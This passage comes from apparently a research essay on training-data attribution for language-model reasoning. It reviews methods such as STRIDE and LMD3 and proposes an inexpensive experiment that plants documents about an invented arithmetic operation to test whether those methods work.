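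LMD3 allows for a very large responsible set, but its clearest pretraining results came from 1,000 neighbours out of 3.5 billion texts. Relying on so few neighbours might suit facts better than procedures, since an embedding model could place a slope question far from JavaScript code that calculates slopes. These pretraining results are also correlations. Questions on common topics may be easier for other reasons, and nobody tested this by removing the dense regions and retraining the model.

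### Testing these methods on reasoning

None of the experiments above on STRIDE, Shapley values, SOURCE, Generalized Group Data Attribution or LMD3 tests whether the method can predict a large language model's loss of reasoning ability when all the data that teaches reasoning is removed.

STRIDE comes closest, with two mathematical examples. When OLMo-2-7B gave a flawed proof that √2 is irrational, the method identified training texts with proofs for √3 and the cube root of 3. Those texts are a plausible source for the proof's structure, but Dagli and colleagues did not remove them to check. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on leaked competition problems. It got at least 82% of them right but improved little on other problems, so finding the leaked problems tests whether STRIDE can trace memorised text.

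A direct test could take little compute if it taught an existing model something new instead of repeating its pretraining. Researchers could invent an operation on two numbers and write 1,000 documents of each of three kinds: explanations in prose, worked examples and code. They would mix these into 100 million tokens of ordinary text and continue training a 7-billion-parameter base model on the result. The queries would be multi-step problems with numbers that appear in none of the documents.

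Researchers can include or leave out each of the three kinds of document, which gives eight combinations. Training on each combination with three random seeds takes 24 runs, with ordinary text replacing whatever is left out. At $2 per processor-hour, and assuming 400 trillion operations per second, the runs would cost about $140. Scoring the passages with a method like LoRIF might add about $12. Even if these estimates are ten times too low, a university group could afford the experiment.

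The 24 runs would measure the effect of removing any combination of the three kinds, and would also give exact Shapley values for them. Researchers could then compare each method's predictions with the measured effects:

- If the summed scores match the effect of removing all three kinds, redundancy isn't a serious problem for this ability.
- If the sums are much too small but the planted documents rank near the top, the weak version of the argument is right for this ability.
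- If ordinary text outranks nearly all the planted documents, the strong version is right for this ability.

For the second and third results, the researchers would also need to rule out estimation error by checking some scores with a more accurate Hessian. They should include a BM25 baseline and leave the operation's invented name out of some documents, because having it in every document would make text search too easy.

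The model would already know ordinary arithmetic, so this experiment would test a narrow new procedure rather than the origins of reasoning in pretraining. To study pretraining itself, researchers could adapt a testbed that Matlin and colleagues sketch for comparing ways to select data. It uses 10 billion tokens sorted into 576 combinations of topic and format, and models with up to about a billion parameters. Such small models may reason too poorly for the test to work, because attribution has little to explain when accuracy is close to chance, as Matlin and colleagues warn.
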